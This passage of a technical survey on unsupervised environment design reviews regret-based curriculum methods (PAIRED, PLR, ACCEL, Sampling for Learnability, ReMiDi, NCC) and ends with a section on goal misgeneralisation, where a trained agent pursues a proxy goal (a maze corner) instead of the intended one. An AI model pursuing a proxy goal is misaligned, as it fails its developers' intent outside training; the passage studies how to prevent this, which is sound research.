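
Mediratta and colleagues also tested a version of PAIRED that kept the antagonist but replaced the learned generator with a program that made random edits to existing mazes. The difference between the two solvers' scores determined which mazes to keep. When the solver also imitated the antagonist, this version solved 79% of the test mazes, PAIRED's highest maze score, against 75% for ACCEL. That gap is within the margin of error, and ACCEL had scored 61% in the earlier comparison, which used fewer training runs.

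## Replayed and edited levels, and whether their scores measure regret

The methods that overtook PAIRED score random levels with a formula meant to approximate regret, then train the solver on the levels that score highest. They need no trained generator or antagonist, but the minimax-regret argument then depends entirely on how well the score approximates regret. Tests published in 2024 found that the usual scores mostly select levels the solver has already mastered.

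### Training only on scored levels

Prioritised level replay (PLR), introduced in 2021, stores past levels and repeats those from which the solver seems to have the most to learn. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* adapted it into robust PLR, which has a minimax-regret guarantee and switches randomly between two kinds of round.

- In a scoring round, a program generates a random level, the solver attempts it, and the program scores the attempt. The solver's weights do not change. If the score is high enough, the level enters the store.
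- In a replay round, the program picks a level from the store. It favours high scores and levels that the solver has not played for a while, whose scores may be out of date. The solver attempts the level and trains on the result, and the program updates the score.

The original PLR also trained the solver in scoring rounds. Robust PLR throws that training data away, which is half of the total when the two kinds of round are equally common. The reason is a corollary about Nash equilibria. Suppose that a share c of training uses levels chosen to maximise the solver's regret, that the rest uses random levels, and that scores lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the solver's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable one by at most

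2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − c).

The excess falls to zero when c = 1, that is, when none of the training is on random levels. If scores run from 0 to 1 and half the training is on random levels, the bound is 1, which every solver satisfies.

Let r be the trained solver's largest regret and r* the smallest achievable. The chosen levels all have regret r and the random ones have regret of at least zero, so the solver's average regret over its training levels is at least c × r. At equilibrium, no other solver has lower average regret on this mix, and a minimax-regret solver would average at most r*. Therefore c × r ≤ r*, so r is at most r*/c.

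For example, suppose random levels are almost always of an ordinary type, but a rare type also exists. The best attainable score is 1 on both. A specialised solver scores 1 on ordinary levels and 0 on rare ones, while a careful solver scores 0.8 on both. If only a tenth of training uses high-regret levels, the specialised solver's average regret is 0.1 and the careful solver's is 0.2, so training favours the specialised solver even though its largest regret is 1. Training only on high-regret levels would favour the careful solver.

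The corollary assumes that the store supplies the levels with the highest true regret. In practice, the store holds only levels that random search has found, and a formula estimates their regret. There is also no proof that training reaches an equilibrium.

The method did well in experiments despite these gaps. After 250 million training steps in mazes, both PLR and robust PLR clearly beat a PAIRED agent trained for 3 billion. Robust PLR solved more test mazes than PLR after the same number of weight updates. In car racing, it beat PLR on the 20 Formula One tracks with half as many updates. The paper suggests that random search may work so well here because regret depends on only a few features of a level, so useful levels turn up fairly often.

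### Small edits to stored levels

PLR finds new levels by random search, so it can replay a stored maze that has a useful dead end but cannot make a harder version of it. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added this ability with a method called ACCEL. After the solver trains on a level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. The solver then attempts the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL adds the level to the store if the level's score is high.

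ACCEL's mazes start as empty rooms and gain walls over many generations of edits. The method relies on regret varying smoothly, so that a level a few edits away from a high-regret level is likely to have high regret too. Since the solver still trains only on stored levels, robust PLR's equilibrium guarantee also applies to ACCEL, under the same assumptions.

In a set of test mazes, ACCEL's typical success rate was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for robust PLR. On terrain for a simulated walker, it produced levels about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% of the simulated experience. POET also needed a hand-written rule that kept only terrain on which the walker scored between 50 and 300, whereas ACCEL selects levels by estimated regret.

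ACCEL's advantage over robust PLR in mazes is uncertain. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, reran both methods with half as many parallel simulations. After 20,000 updates, robust PLR had a solve rate of 65% across 12 test mazes and ACCEL had 60%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Two estimates of regret

Both methods usually score levels with one of two formulas. Both formulas use a value network, trained alongside the solver, that predicts V(s), the reward the solver will collect from situation s onward.

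Positive value loss measures how much better than predicted an attempt went. At each step t, the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at that step and γ slightly discounts later rewards. For an attempt of T steps, the score is

(1/T) × Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ).

The inner sum adds the errors from step t onwards, with a constant λ that gives later errors less weight. The formula ignores negative totals and averages the positive ones. A better result than expected is evidence that the solver could do better than it usually does, which connects the score to regret.

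Maximum Monte Carlo compares the predictions with the highest total reward, R_max, that the solver has ever achieved on the level:

(1/T) × Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)).

Here the comparator is the solver's own best attempt. The two formulas don't need an antagonist, but they can't show that a level is solvable until the solver has solved it. They also depend on the accuracy of the value network. Eva, which works with text prompts, estimates regret from reward-model scores instead.

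A simplified case shows how much that accuracy matters. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0, nothing is discounted (γ = λ = 1), and the prediction stays constant until the attempt ends. If the solver succeeds with probability p and the network correctly predicts p, a success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p. Positive value loss then averages p(1 − p), called learnability. Maximum Monte Carlo gives 1 − p, the true regret, for any level the solver has solved at least once.

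If the network cannot distinguish levels and predicts 0.7 for all of them, every success exceeds the prediction by 0.3. Positive value loss then averages 0.3p, which is highest for levels the solver has mastered. Maximum Monte Carlo gives 0.3 for every level the solver has solved at least once, however reliably. The table gives the scores for a solvable level.

| Success rate p | True regret | Learnability | Positive value loss, network predicts 0.7 | Max. Monte Carlo, accurate network | Max. Monte Carlo, network predicts 0.7 |
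|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

A network that predicts the same value everywhere is an extreme case, but a solver that receives only a small patch of a maze as input often has too little information to determine whether the maze is easy.

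### Testing the estimates

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined what the two formulas select in practice. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot must reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot senses distances with a laser scanner and moves continuously, so the task is closer to real robotics than a grid maze.

For the main test, Rutherford and colleagues took the best solver that PLR had trained with maximum Monte Carlo. They collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with the solver's success rate and with learnability. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly and positively with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the solver had mastered often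 ranked alongside useful ones. They suspect that the value network's poor predictions are the cause, which would fit the calculation above.

They also looked inside the stores during training. The table gives averages over three training runs, and the highest possible learnability is 0.25.

| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
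| Stored by PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random levels, before selection by learnability | 69% | 0.01 |
| Selected by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The solver could already complete most of the levels that PLR and ACCEL had stored as high-regret. Learnability was low even among the 50 highest-scoring levels, so the size of the stores does not fully explain the problem.

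This is strong evidence that the scores were poor guides to what to practise, but less direct evidence about regret, because the correlation plots compare the scores with success rate and learnability, not regret. On a solvable pass/fail level, regret is 1 minus the success rate, so a score that rises with success rate falls as regret rises. But a random level with a success rate of 0 may be impossible, in which case its regret is 0. JaxNav's reward also includes penalties for time and collisions, so regret there depends on more than success rate.

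A training experiment by Rutherford and colleagues gives more direct evidence about regret. They trained one solver on solvable levels only, chosen by an "oracle" score of 1 − p, which is very close to true regret. In single-robot JaxNav, this score was the only alternative that matched training on learnability, both on the solver's worst levels and on hand-designed ones. The same score did badly when they applied it to all random levels, because it favoured impossible ones. Regret was therefore a good guide, but using it required knowing which levels were solvable.

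### Sampling by learnability

Sampling for Learnability, the method Rutherford and colleagues propose, scores levels without a value network. At regular intervals, the current solver attempts each of thousands of random levels several times. The method ranks the levels by p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate on a level, and trains the solver on the top-ranked ones, in some settings mixed with new random levels.

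The factor p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the solver something to reinforce, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. Their product, p(1 − p), is the variance of a pass/fail result and is highest at p = 0.5.

The experiments covered grid mazes, JaxNav with one robot and with four, and XLand-Minigrid, a set of 3 million small grid tasks with different rules and goals. To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small percentage on which each solver did worst, and retested that solver on them. The retest prevents bad luck in the first test from counting against the solver.

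- With one robot, all methods had similar average success rates, but sampling by learnability did better on the worst levels.
- With four robots it beat every other method, while PLR and ACCEL did no better than training on random levels.
- In grid mazes most methods were about equal on hand-designed tests, and sampling by learnability did better on the worst levels. This lead disappeared on a set of easier mazes with fewer walls.
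- In XLand-Minigrid it beat PLR and random levels.

The extra attempts add little training time because they involve no weight updates and thousands of them run in parallel. A training run with one robot took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for robust PLR. The extra attempts would add more time in a slower simulator.

Replacing maximum Monte Carlo with learnability inside PLR and ACCEL also improved their solvers, which suggests that the score was the weak point. Much of the gain comes from leaving out mastered and never-solved levels. A version that chose uniformly among the remaining levels did worse than learnability but still beat the older methods in both JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Another version scored levels by 1 − p but gave zero to levels the solver never completed. This is regret without the never-solved levels, and it matched learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in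 XLand-Minigrid.

### What learnability gives up

A solvable level on which the solver always fails has a regret of 1, the highest possible, but a learnability of 0. Suppose a solver always completes mazes without locked doors and never completes mazes with them, although all are solvable. Learnability is then 0 on every maze, so the score doesn't rank the locked-door mazes above the ones the solver has mastered, even though the solver's regret on them is 1. Low learnability on every level therefore doesn't bound the largest regret, so replacing regret with learnability loses the guarantee that motivated the use of regret.

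The two scores also disagree about levels that the solver completes occasionally. Success rates of 2% and 98% have the same learnability, 0.0196, but regrets of 0.98 and 0.02. A minimax-regret generator would always choose the harder level. Estimating success rates from a few attempts makes the disagreement worse, because a solver with a 2% success rate fails ten times in a row about 82% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero.

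The main defence of learnability is that a solver learns little from a level where every attempt earns the same reward. Regret would direct training to a level with a locked door long before the solver could learn from it. If easier levels teach part of the skill, the solver may improve on those until it sometimes succeeds on the harder one, and learnability will then select it. The strong results on the worst 10,000-level samples fit this account. But those samples came from the same random generator as the training levels, so they provide little evidence about difficult types of level that the generator seldom produces.

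Learnability also differs from regret when outcomes depend on chance. If success depends on a coin flip that no solver can predict, the best attainable success rate is 50%. A perfect solver then has zero regret but the maximum learnability of 0.25, so training would keep selecting a task from which the solver can learn nothing more. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their method to tasks with deterministic rules and pass/fail outcomes. For continuous rewards, they suggest using the variance between repeated attempts, which would have the same weakness.

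### New estimates since 2025

Later researchers have tried to fix the regret estimate instead of replacing it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* argues that positive value loss favors levels where the solver does better than expected, although a hard level should make it do worse. The paper therefore proposes a score called Maximised Negative Advantage, which measures how far the solver's prospects fall during an attempt.

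Let F(m) be the forecast of total reward made m steps after time t. It consists of the rewards collected in those m steps plus the discounted prediction γᵐV(sₜ₊ₘ). Over n steps, the estimate is

[highest of F(0), F(1), …, F(n)] − F(n).

The score averages this over different values of n and over all starting times. For example, an agent's forecast might start at 0.5, rise to 0.8 when it finds a key, and fall to 0 when it runs out of time. The estimate over the whole attempt is then 0.8. If the agent reaches the goal quickly and the forecast only rises, the estimate is 0.

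The score is based on a lower bound on regret. With deterministic rules and a perfect value network, the highest forecast minus the forecast at the start of the attempt cannot exceed the true regret, because a better solver could repeat the same moves up to the high point and do at least as well from there. The method instead subtracts the later forecast F(n), which relies less on the network's predictions but more on the luck of one attempt. As a result, the bound no longer holds. In the example, the estimate is 0.8, although the true regret is at most 0.5 if the highest possible reward is 1.

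A real network can also overrate a hopeless position, which would give impossible levels high scores. To prevent this, the method gives zero to any level with a 0% success rate. Like learnability, it therefore also gives zero to solvable levels that the solver has never completed.

The paper combines this score with a new trained generator, DEGen, which builds a maze while the solver explores it, filling in unfinished squares as they come into the solver's view. The generator can then receive a reward for each part of the maze rather than only one for the whole maze. The table gives average success rates on hand-designed test levels over eight training runs. In the key mazes, the agent must find a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

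| Method and score | Mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, Maximised Negative Advantage | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, Maximised Negative Advantage | 91% | 90% | 21% |
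| DEGen, Maximised Negative Advantage | 96% | 93% | 49% |

PLR with positive value loss solved 3% of the key mazes, far fewer than an agent trained on unselected random levels. Only a small share of random mazes require the key, and positive value loss failed to pick them out. Switching to the new score, with no other change to the method, raised PLR's solve rate to 84%.

In Sokoban, the ranking for ACCEL reversed, with maximum Monte Carlo reaching 51% and the new score 21%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the solvable ones are hard. The paper suggests that a score biased towards easier levels may help there. If so, the best score for training depends on the mix of levels the generator supplies, and good test results do not show that a score is close to regret.

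DEGen's advantage grows with the size of the mazes. When training used key mazes of 21 by 21 squares, DEGen solved 80% of the test levels, while PLR and ACCEL using the same score solved 43% and 31%. Larger mazes have more space to walk around the door, so random search is less likely to produce one that needs the key. But DEGen takes about four times as long to train, and it needs a simulator that provides exact data on which parts of the level the solver can see.

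TRACED, the method of Cho and colleagues, estimates regret by adding a second term to positive value loss. A separate network predicts what the solver will observe after each action, and the second term is the average prediction error multiplied by a constant α. They reason that regret partly reflects a poor understanding of how the environment behaves, which positive value loss leaves out. They also raise a level's priority if training on it was followed by lower estimated regret on other levels, a measure they call co-learnability.

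After 10,000 updates, TRACED solved 66% of the 12 test mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust PLR. That 66% is also slightly higher than either method's score after 20,000 updates, although the lead over robust PLR's 65% is negligible. Most of the improvement seems to come from the prediction error, since in a separate comparison ACCEL solved 49%, TRACED without co-learnability 65%, and the full method 70%. In a shorter test with three training runs on the four-robot version of JaxNav, TRACED beat robust PLR and performed about as well as Sampling for Learnability.

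Cho and colleagues offer a theorem that the added term brings the estimate closer to true regret in the worst case, but their proof does not establish this because it treats an upper limit on one source of error as the error itself. If a solver plays a level perfectly but the level's behaviour is hard to predict, true regret is zero and the added term makes the estimate worse. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that random behaviour in the environment can make the term noisy.

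Neither TRACED nor Maximised Negative Advantage comes with a direct comparison between its scores and true regret. The evidence for both is that solvers trained with them do well on test levels. The comparison would be easy in grid mazes, because a program can find the shortest route to the goal, calculate the best attainable reward from it, and subtract the solver's average reward.

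## When the largest regret cannot be reduced

Even exact regret can be a poor guide to what a solver should practise. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed this with mazes that look identical to the solver but have the goal on opposite sides. No solver can do well on both, so some regret is irreducible. A generator rewarded for regret keeps choosing these mazes and neglects others the solver could still learn from.

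### Two mazes that look the same

The solver walks up a T-shaped corridor and must turn left or right at the top, without seeing the goal. Finding the goal earns 1 and turning the wrong way earns −1. If the solver turns left with probability q, its average score is 2q − 1 when the goal is on the left and 1 − 2q when it is on the right. The best possible score is 1 in either case, so the regrets are 2(1 − q) and 2q. The larger regret is smallest at q = 1/2, where both equal 1.

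Suppose the generator can also choose ordinary mazes, which look different from the T-mazes and which a single solver could learn to complete. A solver earns 0.9 for reaching the goal in these mazes and 0 for failing. The table gives the regret of three possible solvers.

| Maze | Always turns left, solves ordinary mazes | Guesses, fails ordinary mazes | Guesses, solves ordinary mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
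| T-maze, goal on the left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T-maze, goal on the right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary maze | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both guessing solvers satisfy the minimax-regret rule, although one of them fails every ordinary maze. The equilibrium bound holds for both but is useless here, because it limits regret to 1 on mazes where regret cannot exceed 0.9. Manski's defence of the rule does not apply, because the minimax-regret choice is not unique and one solver is plainly worse than the other.

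Training does not break the tie. At equilibrium the generator picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze, because one would give it at most 0.9. The solver then gets no practice on ordinary mazes, so its skill there depends on what it happened to learn earlier. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits average regret into two parts. For a distribution D over tasks,

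average regret = [B − average of V(π, x)] + [average of M(x) − B],

where B is the highest average score that any single solver can achieve on D. Training can remove the first part, and the second is irreducible. With the two T-mazes in equal shares, B is 0, so a guessing solver has no reducible regret and an irreducible regret of 1. Rewarding the generator only for the first part would not solve the problem. It could choose the same T-maze every time, which raises B to 1, and the guessing solver would again fall short by 1.

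Learnability fails here, as it does on coin-flip tasks, because a guessing solver always succeeds half the time. Some theorems exclude such cases. For example, the equilibrium theorem in *SPADE*, which gives the solver zero regret everywhere, assumes that one policy is best on every task.

### Applying the rule again to the remaining tasks

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter rule, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It first finds a minimax-regret solver and fixes its behaviour on the tasks the generator chose. It then applies minimax regret to the remaining tasks, where the solver may change its behaviour only in situations that could not have arisen on the earlier tasks. This repeats until the generator has chosen every task.

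For the formal definition, let a history be everything the solver has observed and done so far on a task, and let H(π, S) be the set of histories that can occur when solver π attempts the tasks in a set S. The refined game for π and S has three rules:

- The solver chooses a policy π′ that acts exactly like π after every history in H(π, S). After any other history it may do anything.
- The generator chooses a task x outside S.
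- The generator gains, and the solver loses, the regret R(π′, x).

Let π₁ and λ₁ be the solver's and generator's strategies at an equilibrium of the ordinary game, and let S₁ be the set of tasks to which λ₁ assigns positive probability. At each later stage i, πᵢ and λᵢ form an equilibrium of the refined game for πᵢ₋₁ and Sᵢ₋₁, and Sᵢ contains the tasks in Sᵢ₋₁ and those to which λᵢ assigns positive probability. The solver πᵢ is Bayesian level-perfect once Sᵢ contains every task.

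In the example, S₁ contains the two T-mazes, where the solver still has to guess. The second game includes only ordinary mazes, and its equilibrium solver completes them all.

No stage changes the solver's regret on earlier tasks, because the solver acts as before in every situation those tasks can produce. A stage also cannot raise the largest regret on the remaining tasks, because the solver could always leave its behaviour unchanged. Every πᵢ therefore still satisfies ordinary minimax regret. The word "Bayesian" refers to a further theorem. After every history that can occur, the final solver acts optimally for some probability distribution over the tasks that could have produced that history, and Bayes' rule updates this distribution as the solver observes more.

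The final solver may still have more regret than necessary on some tasks. Suppose a third T-maze looks like the other two but gives a reward of 0.5 for turning left and 0 for turning right. A solver that always turned left would have no regret there, but a minimax-regret solver must keep guessing, so its regret there is 0.25.

Recalculating minimax regret in every new situation is simpler, but it can destroy the original guarantee. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, the solver sees a signal that indicates which of two tasks it faces and is right 99% of the time, then must bet $100 on which task it is. Following the signal earns $98 on average, so regret is $2 on either task. But both tasks remain possible after the signal, and minimax regret ignores how likely each one is, so a solver that recalculates at that point tosses a coin, and its regret rises to $100.

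### The ReMiDi algorithm

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) plays the refined games one after another. In its theoretical form, each stage has four steps.

1. The program creates a new generator and a new policy.
2. The generator picks a task and the solver attempts it. The solver follows its earlier policies as long as its history could have occurred on tasks from earlier stages, and the new policy after that.
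3. If the attempt reaches a history that was impossible in earlier stages, the program updates the generator and the new policy. Otherwise it discards the attempt.
4. When the generator and the policy reach equilibrium, the program saves both and begins the next stage. It stops once the generators have covered every task.

The practical version uses a store of high-regret levels as the generator, as in robust PLR. In the maze experiments, the program starts a new store after 1,000 rounds and uses at most four. Before adding a level, it repeats the solver's moves on the levels in the earlier stores and compares what the solver would have observed. If the whole attempt matches, it rejects the level. If only part matches, it keeps the level but trains the solver only on the part that differs. All stages share one network, so later training can disturb earlier behaviour.

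Beukman and colleagues first tested the method on six one-step tasks with two actions, A and B. When each task had its own observation, ordinary minimax-regret training brought regret to zero on all six. They then paired the tasks and gave both tasks in each pair the same observation. The last column, calculated from the rewards, gives the lowest possible value of a solver's largest regret on each pair.

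| Pair of tasks | Rewards for A | Rewards for B | Smallest possible largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.1 and 0.7 | 0.1 and −0.7 | 0.175 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.7 and 0.1 | 0.7 and −0.1 | 0.175 |
| 5 and 6 | −1 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 1 |

Ordinary training soon used only tasks 5 and 6, and the solver's regret on the other pairs stayed above the achievable minimum. A solver that tossed a coin on every task would have a largest regret of 0.7 on those pairs, four times the minimum, and would still satisfy minimax regret. ReMiDi reached the minimum on all three pairs.

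In the maze experiment, half of all random levels were T-mazes and half were ordinary mazes with 25 walls. The program computed regret exactly from the shortest route. Over ten training runs, robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi trained on T-mazes only at first and solved more of the test mazes. In a variant, the generator could blindfold the solver. Robust PLR then trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels but solved many test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi.

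The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. When the solver can see which lever is correct, it earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. When it can't, the rewards are 10 and −10, and random guessing has a regret of about 19.7. Regret on the visible version is never more than 2, so a generator that maximises regret picks the hidden version. ReMiDi and robust PLR both found the hidden lever about 1.5% of the time, the rate for guessing. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's solver always pulled the correct lever, while robust PLR's still chose roughly at random.

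The last test mixed levels in which simulated robots walked with levels in which the solver had to guess an arbitrary action, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives average rewards for ordinary walking after training.

| Training method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR, exact or near-exact regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Levels with the lowest reward | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
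| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain irreducible regret, so the results show that stagnation can happen but not that it is common. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because one solver could do well on every level and partly because the regret estimates were poor. They expect it to matter more as estimates improve. Newer scores, such as the one in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, are designed to provide better estimates.

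ReMiDi has to solve several games instead of one, and in the worst case it needs as many stages as tasks. It also requires a way to determine which histories the earlier tasks can produce. A deterministic simulator can check this directly, but without one, a trained model would have to estimate it.

### An ambiguous prompt

The same problem arises with the first section's request to summarise a contract, by which two users mean different things. In the hypothetical scores below, the best attainable score is 1 for each user, and asking a question lowers the score by 0.1 because it delays the answer.

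| Response | Score from user who wants risks | Score from user who wants a plain account | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal risks | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain account | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Some of both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Clarifying question, then the right summary | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Without asking the question, the solver can get its regret no lower than 0.4, and a generator would keep choosing this prompt over any with lower regret. Asking reduces the regret only to 0.1, because the comparator is a policy that happens to give each user the right summary immediately. Regret would fall to zero only if asking carried no penalty and the answer always made clear which summary was right. If the solver still wrote the wrong summary a fifth of the time after asking, its regret would be 0.3. Even so, asking makes stagnation less likely, because more of the other prompts then have higher regret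 than this one.

This works only if the reward model scores the whole conversation. If it scores only the first reply, the question must score well by itself.

A reward model that is given only the prompt and response also hides the ambiguity, because it gives each response the same score whoever asked. The request becomes a single task with a single best response, so measured regret can reach zero while one of the users still gets the wrong summary. If the training system treated the two users as separate tasks, ReMiDi could settle on a response to this prompt and go on to train on others. But its test for matching histories would count a paraphrase of the request as new, so the generator could produce the same ambiguity again in different words.

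### Why training can circle an equilibrium

ReMiDi's guarantee also depends on reaching an equilibrium in every game it plays. In the first section's example with an easy and a hard prompt, players who kept giving their best reply to each other's last move went round in a cycle, and players who take small gradient steps can do the same. If the generator plays the easy prompt with probability p and the solver plays A with probability q, the expected regret is

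3/11 + 0.55 × (5/11 − p) × (q − 1/11).

Let x = 5/11 − p be the generator's excess use of the hard prompt and y = q − 1/11 the solver's excess use of A. The generator gains when the product xy rises, and the solver gains when it falls. If they take turns and absorb the constant 0.55 into the step size η, their gradient steps are

x ← x + ηy, then y ← y − ηx.

Each player's step depends only on how far the other player's mix is from equilibrium, so the step does not shrink as the player nears its own equilibrium mix. For example, the solver keeps shifting towards B as long as the hard prompt is more common than it would be at equilibrium, so the solver overshoots.

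Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, analysed games of this form in which x and y can be any numbers. When the players move simultaneously, x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² every round, so they spiral away from the equilibrium. When they take turns, x² + y² + ηxy never changes, so for step sizes below 2 they stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium and never converge to it. At η = 1/2, one circuit takes about 12 rounds.

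The excesses largely cancel over a circuit, so the players' average strategies approach the equilibrium. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) proved that the error of these averages shrinks as 1/T over T rounds when the players alternate steps, compared with the standard guarantee of 1/√T for simultaneous steps. Their main result requires an equilibrium that gives every option a positive probability. Regret games often have no such equilibrium, since the generator never plays impossible prompts or, in the T-maze example, ordinary mazes. For these games, Nan and colleagues prove the faster rate only near an equilibrium.

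Averages are also awkward for neural networks, because averaging the weights of several networks does not average their behaviour.

### A proof of convergence for one solver

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) showed in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* that unequal step sizes can help. If the generator learns much faster than the solver, the generator stays close to its best response, so the solver's steps approximately reduce its worst-case loss instead of just responding to the generator's latest move. The proof of the faster of their two guarantees requires the generator's best response to change gradually as the solver changes.

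With ordinary regret, the best response can change abruptly, because the generator puts all its weight on one level until another has higher regret. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* smooths this out with a method called NCC. The generator is a list of probabilities y₁, …, y_N over N fixed levels, and it maximises

Σ yᵢ R(π, i) − α Σ yᵢ log yᵢ,

while the solver minimises the same quantity. The second term is an entropy bonus, and α sets its strength. The generator's best response now gives each level a probability proportional to exp(R(π, i)/α), which changes smoothly.

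The convergence theorem has four main assumptions:

- The list of levels is fixed and finite, attempts have a maximum length, and rewards are bounded.
- The solver's action probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, and each action always has at least a small probability.
- The generator gives every level at least a small minimum probability.
- The level's score is regret, or another score that rises exactly as the solver's reward falls.

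For any chosen ε > 0, training with suitable step sizes then passes through a solver at which the gradient of the worst-case objective is smaller than ε. The number of updates needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε⁴. This result is weaker than a guarantee of finding a minimax-regret solver, because a small gradient means only that small changes to the weights would barely help. The solver may still be far from the best one, and it need not be the last one that training produces.

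The entropy bonus also changes the objective. If we ignore the minimum probabilities, even a perfect minimiser of the new objective could have a largest regret up to α × log N above the smallest achievable. With the paper's settings for regret in mazes, α = 0.032 and N = 4,000, this bound is about 0.27.

The bonus does not fix stagnation either. At the same α, a T-maze with a regret of 1 is about 23 times as likely to be chosen as an ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9. Once the solver has reduced its regret on the ordinary maze to 0.5, the T-maze is about six million times as likely to be chosen, and only the minimum probability keeps the ordinary maze in training.

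In practice, NCC relaxes most of the theorem's conditions because they hurt performance. It usually replaces low-scoring levels with new ones during training, uses a more complex learning algorithm, and can use scores other than regret. The experiments covered three environments, with ten training runs for each method.

- In grid mazes with up to 60 walls, NCC with exact regret improved the average solve rate. It also clearly beat every other method on each solver's worst solvable levels.
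- In XLand-Minigrid, NCC beat earlier methods by a wide margin, but only when it scored levels by learnability. A run took about 3.5 hours, compared with 9.3 for Sampling for Learnability and 2.8 for PLR.
- In Craftax, a more complex game, NCC used a version of learnability for continuous rewards. It beat PLR but did about as well as Sampling for Learnability with the same score.

The maze result is the best evidence for minimax regret because NCC used exact regret there and improved performance in the worst cases. NCC's largest gain was in XLand-Minigrid, where it used learnability instead of regret and set α to zero. That version therefore lacked both the opposed rewards and the entropy bonus that the proof relies on.

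## Goal misgeneralisation in mazes: a guarantee and its test

A solver can have high regret on a task because it lacks the necessary skill or because it uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues introduced the term "goal misgeneralisation" for the second failure in 2022. Suppose we train a mouse to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, so training may produce either behaviour. If we move the cheese, a mouse that learned to go to the corner still finds its way through the maze but ends up in an empty corner.

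*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that near-optimal minimax regret rules out goal misgeneralisation under certain assumptions, while near-optimal average reward does not. The paper then tests training with each objective in small grid worlds.

### Levels that separate two goals

The true goal is the one the developer intends, here reaching the cheese. The proxy goal is one that produces similar behaviour in most training levels, here reaching the corner. The paper classifies levels by comparing the two:

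- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there scores more than C below the best attainable score for the true goal.

A maze is non-distinguishing when the cheese is in the corner, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the maze is distinguishing, because a mouse can go to the corner and wait there until time runs out. The definition requires only "some" such policy because walls may seal off the corner, in which case every policy is equally good at the proxy goal, including one that ignores the cheese. A maze with unreachable cheese is always non-distinguishing, because every policy scores zero.

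Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the solver then rarely trains on the levels that make up most of deployment.

### Two theorems and an example

Real training never reaches an exact optimum, so both theorems allow an error ε. In Theorem 1, scores run from 0 to 1.

**Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, there is a solver whose average reward in training is within ε of the best possible, but that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment. Its average reward in deployment, measured by the true goal, is more than βC below the best possible.

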